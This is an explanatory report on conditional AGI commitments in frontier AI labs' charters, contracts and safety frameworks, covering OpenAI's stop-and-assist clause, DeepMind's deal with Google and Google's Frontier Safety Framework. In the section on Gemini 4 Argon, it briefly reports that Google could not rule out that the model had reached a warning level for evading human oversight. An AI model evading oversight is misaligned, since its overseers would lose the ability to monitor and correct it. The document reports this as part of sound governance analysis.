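# AGI clauses and safety triggers in frontier AI labs' charters and contracts, and how they have been enforced

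## How a conditional commitment is built, and what "AGI" means in one

Several leading AI companies have promised to change their behavior once their technology reaches a stated point. Many of these promises concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or beats people across most kinds of work. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-minded rival that came close to AGI first. Its later contract with Microsoft, its main commercial partner, said Microsoft's rights would change once AGI arrived. DeepMind negotiated with Google, which bought it in 2014, over who would control AGI. Anthropic said it would pause if its models became dangerous before its safeguards were ready.

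A conditional commitment is a promise to do something, or to refrain from it, if a stated event (the trigger) occurs. Such promises are little burden while the event is far off, but they tend to fall due when a great deal of money is at stake. A lot therefore depends on the exact wording and on who gets to apply it.

### Why labs made these promises

The motives are best documented at OpenAI, because old emails came out after Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) contains a selection from 2015 to 2018. OpenAI chose the emails to help its own case, so they are a poor guide to who was right in the dispute, but they show what the founders feared.

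OpenAI's founders feared that one person or company would own AGI. In September 2017, two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They agreed with Elon Musk that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, but they also told Musk that the control he was demanding over OpenAI would let him do the same.

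In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of its principles, OpenAI also expressed concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The next sentence begins with "Therefore" and contains the promise to stand aside for a safer rival.

But AGI looked expensive to build. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to go from 600 of the specialised chips that train AI to 5,000 as soon as possible, and believed that less than $10 billion of hardware could ultimately be enough to build AGI. In December 2018 Musk, who had left the board, told his former colleagues to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". Donors rarely give that much, and investors who do expect profits and usually some control. With a conditional promise, a lab could sell investors a share of the business as it is, while excluding from the deal what happens if the business succeeds beyond a certain point.

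OpenAI also had a more self-interested motive. In a January 2018 email, Brockman called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool. A promise that wins over recruits and governments is worth making even if the lab never expects to carry it out. That doesn't show that anyone was insincere, but it is a reason to read the text closely.

### Five questions to ask of any clause

The earliest example in those emails predates OpenAI's public launch. In November 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, proposed a bylaw under which any technology that might compromise humanity's safety would need the board's consent before release. The proposal has a trigger and a consequence. It is silent on who decides that a given technology is dangerous enough to go to the board at all, and if the engineers think it harmless, the board may never hear of it. Five questions expose gaps like this one:

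1. What triggers the commitment?
2. Who decides that the trigger has occurred?
3. What follows?
4. Who can enforce it?
5. Who can change it, and how?

An imaginary lab, Larkfield, posts this on its website: "If we build a system that can do the work of an expert chemist, we will not sell access to it until it is safe."

The trigger is hard to apply because chemists plan experiments, read papers and handle glassware, and a system might do the first two very well and the third not at all. Nobody is assigned to decide whether the trigger has been met, so in practice Larkfield's management decides, and the company loses revenue if the answer is yes. The promise only stops Larkfield from selling access, so it may still use the system itself, give it away or train a stronger one. The promise also lapses when the system is "safe", and the clause leaves that judgement open too. No customer or member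 of the public has an obvious right to sue, and Larkfield can edit the page at any time.

A tighter version might read: "If an outside laboratory that our investors have approved finds that a system scores above 80% on a named chemistry test, we will neither sell nor use it until the same laboratory certifies our safeguards; any investor may enforce this term, and changing it requires the consent of all of them." Each question now has an answer, but the answers may still be bad. For example, the test may measure the wrong thing, and the investors may all prefer to waive the term.

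### Where the promise sits, and what that makes it worth

The last two questions depend mostly on the kind of document. On a website, Larkfield's sentence is a published policy, as are OpenAI's Charter and the safety frameworks in which labs link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, graded six arrangements for governing AI and found the labs' voluntary commitments the weakest. The labs write the standards, judge their own compliance and revise the text, and no outside body can object. Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's grades, but it is hard to dispute that the labs control the text. In April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?*, Altman published five new principles for OpenAI, including a pledge to be more open about when and why its operating principles change.

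Publishing a promise carries some legal risk. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a law firm's commentary, argues that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can pursue a broken AI promise as deception. The agency would read the words as a reasonable consumer would, so clever drafting may not protect the company. The argument seems strongest for promises about the product a customer is buying. It is weak for a promise to stand aside for a competitor, which few ChatGPT subscribers can have relied on. The theory is modelled on the agency's privacy cases, most of which ended in settlements, so courts have had few chances to test it.

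Larkfield could instead put its promise in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a company under state law. Changing the certificate takes a formal amendment. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines a PBC as a for-profit company with one or more public benefits written into its certificate. It requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit.

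The word "balance" gives directors wide discretion. A director who is informed and disinterested when making such a decision satisfies the duty to the company and its stockholders, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the result. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the intended beneficiaries, who cannot sue over the balance even if the PBC names all of humanity as its beneficiary. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue, or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Not For Private Gain (2026), a watchdog group critical of OpenAI's recent restructuring, values the OpenAI nonprofit's partial stake in the business at close to $200 billion, which would make 2% of the whole company worth at least about $4 billion.

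OpenAI's certificate of incorporation goes further than the statute by requiring directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns, on safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain attributes this requirement to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who insisted on it in 2025.

Courts enforce private contracts, but usually only the parties can sue to enforce them, and the parties can change the terms whenever they agree. They can also keep the text secret. If both parties want to drop a term that protects the public, usually no one else can enforce it.

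A lab can also tie a published policy into its contracts. According to *OpenAI LP* (2019), the company's investors and employees signed agreements that its obligation to the Charter came first, even at the expense of their financial stake. These agreements protect OpenAI against an investor who complains that the mission cost them money. They do much less if the company neglects the mission, because an investor who profits from that neglect has little reason to sue.

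When a lab makes a commitment to a regulator, an outsider has the job of caring whether it is kept. The main example is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. The attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for a list of commitments. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to any change in the company's mission.

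Under the memorandum, the company "will publish" the Charter as a description of the principles it will use. Not For Private Gain reads this as a duty to adopt those principles, which is a fair reading. But edits to the Charter are not on the list of changes that require 21 days' notice, so it is unclear how firmly the memorandum holds OpenAI to the present text.

Statutes are the only documents on the list that a lab cannot amend, but recent AI statutes rely heavily on documents that it can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the more demanding US state bills had stalled while those mirroring industry practice had passed. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) likewise observes that new legislation builds the companies' own frameworks into reporting duties.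 Under California's SB 53, a lab faces penalties if it breaks the framework it wrote to comply with the law. A July 2026 article, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that current laws provide no remedy when a lab rewrites its policy instead of breaking it.

### What the Charter means by AGI

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at ...". This is clear enough as a statement of ambition, but almost every word is open to interpretation when the definition is used as a trigger.

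*Highly autonomous* is a matter of degree. A system that works alone for a day and then needs an engineer to check the result meets some standards of autonomy but not others. The plural "systems" is also ambiguous, since it could mean one machine that does everything or a collection of specialists. In 2026, for example, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By the company's account, an internal model produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra, a different and weaker model, formalised and verified it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) cautions against crediting one system with the combined work of several.

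*Outperform* means that a system must do better than humans, not just match them, but the Charter does not specify whether it must do better on quality, speed or cost, or whether the comparison is with a typical worker or the best in the field. *Most* presumably means more than half, but the Charter does not say whether to count tasks, jobs, hours or wages. *Economically valuable work* appears to include plumbing and surgery as well as programming, but not raising one's own children.

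In a hypothetical town with 100 paid workers, 45 do desk jobs at $100,000 a year each, and 55 do hands-on jobs, such as nursing and roofing, at $50,000. A new system does all the desk work better than people do, without supervision, but none of the hands-on work. Ana measures economic value by wages. Desk work accounts for $4.5 million of the town's $7.25 million in wages, or 62%, so she concludes that the system is AGI. Ben counts workers instead, and concludes that it isn't AGI because it outperforms only 45 of the 100. They agree on what the system can do, and both ways of measuring are reasonable.

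Once the system is on sale, desk wages may fall. If they drop to $40,000, desk work makes up only 40% of the town's wages, and by Ana's measure the same system is no longer AGI. To prevent this, a contract would have to fix a date for measuring the economy. The Charter specifies no date, test or judge.

Other definitions would give different answers. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) used "AGI" for systems that reach or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Neither money nor roofing matters under that definition, so Ben might well side with Ana. The paper also notes that OpenAI had begun using a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

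A public argument much like Ana and Ben's took place in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. The researcher Gary Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks, drawn up with Miles Brundage, of which a system should complete at least eight.

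Benchmarks did not settle whether Astra was AGI. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the goal in unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between steps. The test's makers warn that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman acknowledged that the line is personal and guessed that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". That is a reasonable way to talk about a technology, but it is too imprecise to determine how two companies divide billions of dollars.

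### Capability, money or a verdict

Drafters have tried three ways of turning this into something usable. One is a capability trigger, which depends on what a system can do. The Charter's definition and the capability thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy are both examples. Capability triggers target what people are worried about, but capabilities are hard to measure. A narrower test is easier to apply but more likely to miss the danger.

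A profit threshold is much easier to check, because accountants can count profit already earned. But the "sufficient AGI" test reportedly added to the Microsoft–OpenAI contract in 2023 depended on a system's *ability* to generate a set amount of profit, so someone would have to judge what the system would earn in future. Profit is also a poor proxy for danger or generality, since a narrow, harmless product can be very profitable and a hazardous one might never go on sale.

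The remaining option is to let a named body decide, as with the expert panel that was to verify any AGI declaration under the October 2025 version of that contract. Such a body can give a definite answer without prior agreement on a definition. The parties may then argue instead about who appoints the members, what evidence they see, and whether anyone must ask them to decide. If the panel has to apply a phrase like "most economically valuable work", its members will face the same choice as Ana and Ben, and the outcome will depend on which reading gets more votes.

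## DeepMind's agreement with Google over who would control AGI

The earliest known deal over who would control AGI dates from Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, and Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the sale. He wanted Google's money and computing power without handing over control of what DeepMind might build. The founders reportedly secured an ethics board, a ban on military use of their technology, and a contract about AGI. Neither company has published the text of these terms.

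### What the founders obtained

Most of what the public knows about the contract comes from Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, which The Economist's magazine 1843 published in March 2019. A person familiar with the sale told Hodson that the companies had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement", drafted by senior London barristers, in the year before the sale closed. Under the agreement, a panel called the Ethics Board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. The wider deal also stopped Google from taking over DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally.

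Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, but attributes the account of the agreement to only one. A second unnamed source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days". The agreement probably existed, since DeepMind had a clear opportunity to deny it and did not. The first source's claim that the board gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of AGI is less certain, because outsiders cannot check it against the agreement's text.

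What Hodson reports gives only partial answers to the five questions:

1. *Trigger:* DeepMind creates AGI. Nobody has reported how the contract defines the term, or whether it does.
2. *Who decides:* presumably the Ethics Board, though it is unclear who could bring the question before it.
3. *What follows:* the board controls the technology. That might mean a veto over selling it, custody of the code or the power to switch it off.
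4. *Who can enforce it:* DeepMind, against Google.
5. *Who can change it:* DeepMind and Google, in private.

The agreement is hard to enforce against Google because Google became DeepMind's only shareholder. A sole shareholder can normally replace a company's directors, and the directors decide whether the company sues. Suppose a conglomerate buys Larkfield, an imaginary chemistry lab, and signs a contract leaving control of the lab's most powerful system to an independent panel. Five years later, the conglomerate wants the system. Larkfield's directors object, so the conglomerate appoints new ones, who sign a one-page release from the contract. No court hears about the release, and the public doesn't either, because the contract was never disclosed.

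Larkfield's founders could have prevented this by giving someone outside the group a right to object. For instance, an independent foundation could have held the patents and code, or the founders could have signed the contract personally, so that they could sue even after losing their jobs. DeepMind's founders may have done something similar, but Hodson doesn't report it.

A secret contract between a parent company and its subsidiary can still influence both, but only while each needs the other. It records what they agreed, and the parent may lose people it wants to keep if it breaks the contract. Hodson thought Hassabis's real power came from his researchers' loyalty. Many felt closer to him than to Google, and Google preferred having them at DeepMind to losing them to Facebook or Apple.

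### An early test with hospital records

Google's absorption of DeepMind's health division in 2018 tested DeepMind's autonomy, though it did not involve AGI. The division, which Suleyman led, supplied British hospitals with Streams, an app meant to warn doctors when a patient's condition worsened. In 2016 Suleyman had written that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. Google announced the move in November 2018, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice.

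The division also had an Independent Review Panel. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than oversight, according to people Hodson interviewed. They said Suleyman had scoffed at Bracken's request that members get the powers of non-executive directors. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this, and the panel's head, Julian Huppert, defended the panel, saying its members could speak freely in public.

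DeepMind denied breaking the data promise, saying that no hospital contract had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospital's consent. If so, the hospitals had a veto that DeepMind's own review panel lacked, because the hospitals were outside parties with signed contracts. The AGI agreement had no comparable outside party to enforce it.

### The failed bid for independence

DeepMind's founders evidently considered the 2014 terms inadequate, because they spent years seeking a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the effort had failed. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), the founders' proposals included a legal form used by nonprofit groups. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Hassabis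 told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the negotiations were over. This account again relies on unnamed people familiar with the plans and the call.

The founders' reasons are clearer than Google's, but the accounts suggest that Google had little reason to keep paying for technology it might not be allowed to control. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, by Hodson's figures. It spent £200 million on staff and billed other companies in the group owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, only £54 million for its services. An independent DeepMind would have needed someone to cover those losses. The founders' bargaining position was strongest before the sale, when by Hodson's account DeepMind had plenty of cash and no need to sell.

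On the same call, Hassabis said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. It is unclear whether this was the 2014 board with new members or a replacement for it. Either way, a panel of Google executives is a poor check on Google. Neither company has reported a decision by the original board, and its membership was never public. DeepMind launched a separate "ethics and society" unit in October 2017, as reported in IndustryWeek's *Alphabet's DeepMind Forms Ethics Unit for Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Its task was to study the effects of AI, not to control it.

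Google then removed most of what separated the two organisations. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. Even if the 2014 agreement is still in force, the merger makes it harder to apply, because the agreement covered DeepMind's AGI technology and Google's Gemini models now come from the combined unit. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (Axios, 2026). He keeps some influence but no longer runs the laboratory, whose main protection had been its staff's loyalty to him.

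Google has not declared that it has built AGI, so the 2014 clause has never come into effect. Neither Google nor DeepMind has announced that the clause has ended. OpenAI's founders shared the fear behind the clause and set up their lab partly as a counterweight to Google.

### The military promise

There is better evidence for the ban on military use than for the AGI agreement, because Hassabis himself told interviewers after the 2014 sale that Google had agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military and intelligence work. In 2018 Google adopted AI principles for the whole company, including a pledge not to build weapons or surveillance tools that violate international norms. But these principles prohibited less than the 2014 promise, since Google said it would keep working with militaries in other areas.

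Google deleted the pledge on 4 February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the accompanying blog post, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should help support national security. In December 2025 the US Defense Department began offering Gemini to its own staff. As Hassabis has described the 2014 terms, they prohibited this use. If Google and DeepMind formally released each other from the promise, they did so privately. Hassabis, the founder best placed to object, had publicly defended the new policy.

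### What Google promises now

Google's present commitment is a published policy with much narrower triggers than AGI. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, sets five "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Three concern misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. The other two concern AI research. The higher of these is the closest the framework comes to an AGI trigger, and a model reaches it when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

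Before first releasing a new frontier model externally, Google tests how close it is to each critical level. Alert thresholds, set slightly lower, are supposed to give warning before a model reaches one. If a model reaches a critical level, staff must write a safety case arguing that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google will release the model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts that argument.

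The framework does not identify this body, and its governance section is a single paragraph about clear responsibilities, internal reviews and escalation procedures. In its outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomed the addition of lower warning levels and tighter security, but found the governance section thin and the whole scheme dependent on internal judgement. The 2014 Ethics Board at least included founders whose interests differed from Google's.

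Google's promise to withhold an unsafe model from outsiders is reasonably firm, but its other commitments are looser. For the misuse levels, Google requires deployment safeguards only for external release, not for internal use or further development. For the AI research levels, it also requires them for high-risk internal use, but still not for further development. Google sets security conditions for continuing to develop a model, to prevent its theft, but it can meet them by judging its existing security adequate. None of the five levels therefore commits Google to stop training.

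Google also allows itself to consider rivals' releases when it assesses its own models. If a rival has already released a model that helps attackers, with weak safeguards, Google may count that as a reason to think an equally capable model of its own would add little risk. This is sound for one company deciding alone, because withholding a model does less good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But if every lab reasons this way, the least careful one lowers the standard for all of them. Google acknowledges part of the problem, writing that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. It recommends very strong security for the automation level, but insists that the entire field must adopt it.

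No provision lets an outsider challenge Google's decisions, although California's SB 53 and similar laws may add some pressure. Google says only that it "aims" to share information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It reserves the right to change its approach, and published four versions of it between May 2024 and April 2026.

### Late reports and models close to the line

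Google's clearest lapse so far was in disclosure. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to publish its models' capabilities and limitations and to be transparent about its risk assessments. In spring 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, the document where labs normally report this information. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but Google still hadn't published one a week later.

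Google said that the model was experimental and that it would publish the card once the model was public and stable. Android Police's *Google Gemini's frenzied AI releases seem to sideline AI safety reports* pointed out that this did not explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model that Google did not class as experimental, also lacked a card. Google then published a 2.5 Pro card that an AI governance expert called meagre, and told Fortune that fuller safety reports would come "once per model family". The Seoul promise, as Fortune describes it, had no deadline, so Google could argue that it was late but had not broken the promise. But a safety report is much less useful for deciding whether to rely on a model if it comes out after people have started using it.

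Google was more forthcoming in October 2026 with Gemini 4 Argon, publishing a 217-page safety report. Its main finding, quoted in Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, is that Google "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information. Google also could not rule out that the model had reached a lower warning level for evading human oversight. It added safeguards, and had already staged the release. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, on 30 September Google gave the model only to trusted cybersecurity partners and said it would refine its protections before widening access.

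Google delayed sales of its strongest model to most customers, which looks like a safety policy working under commercial pressure. The delay is weaker evidence that a trigger bound Google, because Google must write a safety case only when a model reaches a critical level, not when it is approaching one. Zvi finds the major labs' practical decisions reasonable so far, but objects that they increasingly run many tests and then judge the results as a whole. That approach depends entirely on the people in charge taking the policy seriously.

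The AI research levels leave even more to Google's judgement. A model reaches the lower level when its use has "substantially" accelerated AI progress from historical rates, and Google may use information about its own progress to decide whether it has. In its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration, though it was automating some parts of the work. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said of Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, that researchers and models were working together "to advance capabilities faster" (Hindustan Times, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*). Both statements can be true, depending on how much acceleration counts as substantial.

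Carbon also went first to a subset of cyber defenders, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), before Google opened it to paying subscribers in November. On 23 November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page still did not list it separately.

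## OpenAI's Charter promise to stop competing and assist a safer rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Unlike the secret contract in which DeepMind's founders tried to settle control of AGI with their buyer, this promise was public, and keeping it would require the company to give up far more.

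OpenAI wanted to prevent a race in which labs skip safety work to save time. A leading lab is less likely to test its systems patiently if another lab is only a few months behind. If the second lab drops out and lends the leader its researchers and computers, the leader can slow down. The promise also fits OpenAI's statement that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build safe and beneficial AGI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Brockman making the same point: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

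### What would trigger the promise

The rival must first be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". "Value-aligned" presumably means committed to benefiting humanity, but it could also mean sharing OpenAI's own values, which is a narrower test. "Safety-conscious" describes an attitude, and a lab can worry about safety and still build something dangerous. OpenAI set no minimum standard for a rival's tests or security. "Project" could cover a company, a government programme or one team inside a larger firm, so OpenAI might have to decide whether it can help a careful research team without helping the less careful company that owns it.

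OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of what "comes close" might mean. This is the most precise part of the clause, but OpenAI wrote only that a typical trigger "might be" this one, so it is free to use another. It also didn't define success. Suppose four labs are all certain to build AGI within two years and are equally likely to be first. All four meet the condition if success means building AGI at all, but none does if it means building AGI first, because each has only a 25% chance of that.

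"Before we do" is ambiguous too. Suppose OpenAI's directors think Larkfield, an imaginary rival, has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, while OpenAI has a 70% chance and passed 50% first. If the phrase means "before we build AGI", the clause applies, because Larkfield is close and OpenAI hasn't finished. The clause doesn't apply if the phrase means "before we come close", because OpenAI came close first. The first reading does more to prevent a race, since labs have most reason to cut corners when they are nearly level. Oddly, though, it would require each lab to stop competing and help the other if Larkfield had made the same promise.

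It is also unclear what OpenAI would have to do. To stop competing, it might only have to stop training larger models while still selling ChatGPT, or it might have to close every product that takes customers from the rival. The promise covers only "this project", so OpenAI could go on competing with everyone else. Assisting the rival could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over staff and chips.

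OpenAI left these details to "case-by-case agreements", with no deadline for reaching one and no guarantee that the rival would want one. It also didn't name anyone to decide whether the trigger has occurred, so the decision falls by default to OpenAI's executives and directors, who would be voting to give up much of their own business. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under its new structure, reports that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

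Even directors without such a conflict would find the question hard, because they would have to estimate a competitor's progress from outside. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 OpenAI post, Altman and Brockman complained that they often make important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards.

### Has it already been triggered?

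One can argue that OpenAI should already have stopped competing, on the grounds that AGI is more likely than not within two years and at least one safety-conscious rival, most obviously Anthropic, is about as close to it as OpenAI is.

By late 2026 the first premise was hard to dismiss. Industry leaders were already arguing about whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that he strongly expected the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly develop their successors. In November he added, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, that AI could conceivably produce an avalanche of advances in basic training methods as soon as 2027. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter saying that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating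 AI research (reprinted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

None of these people gave a probability of reaching AGI as the Charter defines it, and a system that automates AI research might not meet that definition, since it still can't do physical work such as roofing. But Pachocki argues that AI can become very dangerous once it exceeds enough human abilities, even if it doesn't exceed all of them. If he is right, waiting for a system that literally meets the definition would defeat the purpose of the clause, because the race would become dangerous before then.

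The second premise is harder to establish because labs withhold their strongest models. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, came from an unreleased model stronger than Astra. Rivals may have unreleased models too, so outsiders can't reliably rank the labs by their products. On the looser reading of "before we do", the ranking doesn't matter much, since Anthropic only has to be close. On the stricter reading, OpenAI has a good defence unless a rival got close first. If OpenAI has already built AGI, as Brockman suggested in September, no rival can now beat it and the clause can no longer apply.

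Anthropic can reasonably claim to be safety-conscious, since it publishes a policy on pausing dangerous work and in November 2026 announced a delay in training its next model. But *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him, writing that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

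OpenAI could cite these remarks as proof that Anthropic is not safe enough to help. But people who take safety seriously are more likely to admit such a problem, and the clause does not require the rival to have solved it. If it did, OpenAI would not have to help anyone, since Pachocki believes no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Whether Anthropic is "value-aligned" depends on which meaning OpenAI adopts. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reports that Anthropic refused in February 2026 to give the Trump administration unrestricted military use of its AI, and that OpenAI then signed its own deal with the Department of War. The two companies evidently disagree about at least one important use of the technology. That disagreement counts against Anthropic if a rival must share OpenAI's values,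 but the refusal might count in Anthropic's favour if a rival only has to be committed to humanity's benefit.

OpenAI's best reply on the merits is that withdrawing would no longer stop the race. The clause works well when there is one careful leader and one careful follower. If OpenAI withdrew in favour of Anthropic today, Google and the Chinese labs would presumably continue, leaving Anthropic with competitors close behind. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made a similar argument about the United States in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a serious objection, but OpenAI made no exception for third parties in 2018, and a careful lab would still gain from having one fewer rival and many more researchers.

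The argument is reasonably strong on the looser reading, where its weakest point is whether AGI in the Charter's sense is two years away. It probably fails on the stricter reading, because nobody has shown that a rival got close before OpenAI did. OpenAI gets to choose between the readings, and it does not appear to have announced a choice or said whether the clause applies to any rival. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) asked the company to disclose any information on how it would implement the clause. The closest thing to an answer came a year later, when Altman and Brockman wrote that AI developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while working on common standards. They weren't discussing the Charter, but their position is hard to reconcile with preparing to stop competing.

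### The antitrust problem

Keeping the promise could also break US competition law, depending on how OpenAI did it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Because Section 1 covers only agreements, OpenAI could decide alone to stop training new models, or even close ChatGPT, without breaching it. OpenAI has already made smaller stops of this kind. In September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, and said the pause had "a real competitive cost".

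The risk comes from the "case-by-case agreements". A bare agreement between competitors for one of them to leave the market is illegal in itself, and courts don't ask whether it did any good. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), where two companies sold courses for Georgia's bar exam. One agreed to withdraw from the state and license its materials to the other for a share of the revenue. The price of the course then rose from $150 to more than $400. OpenAI's clause is similar because one competitor would withdraw and assist the other. OpenAI might not ask for money, but an agreement not to compete can be illegal without any payment.

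OpenAI also could not rely on its good intentions as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. OpenAI would be making much the same argument if it claimed that competing to build AGI was too dangerous.

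Helping a rival is easier to defend under antitrust law than agreeing to stop competing with it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes ways labs could help each other, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents, exchanging alignment methods and sharing computing power for safety work. Felstead thinks such cooperation could reduce catastrophic risks, but worries that labs will avoid it for fear of an antitrust case, even where the fear is unfounded. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Felstead proposes that Congress build on existing protections for joint research and that regulators issue guidance.

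These reforms would only partly help with the Charter. Felstead expects collaborating labs to keep competing on products, which is a large part of why their cooperation looks harmless. Under the stop-and-assist clause, however, OpenAI would stop competing. Legal protection for joint safety research might therefore cover OpenAI's assistance to its rival but not its withdrawal from competition.

OpenAI could lower the antitrust risk by separating its decision to stop competing from its assistance to the rival. It could announce on its own that it was stopping, then publish its safety research for everyone, including the rival. But the rival would get less help, and OpenAI would have no promise that the rival would use its lead to slow down. A merger would allow much closer cooperation, but the authorities would have to review it and might well object to combining two of the largest AI companies.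 An act of Congress permitting the arrangement would be safer still, but OpenAI could not count on Congress passing one within two years.

### Does the promise still stand?

The clause nearly lapsed during OpenAI's restructuring. When the company first announced its plans in December 2024, it did not say whether the new business would adopt the Charter, and Not For Private Gain concluded that the stop-and-assist promise would have lapsed by default. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, then negotiated a list of commitments in exchange for not opposing the restructuring. One is that the public benefit corporation (PBC) will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

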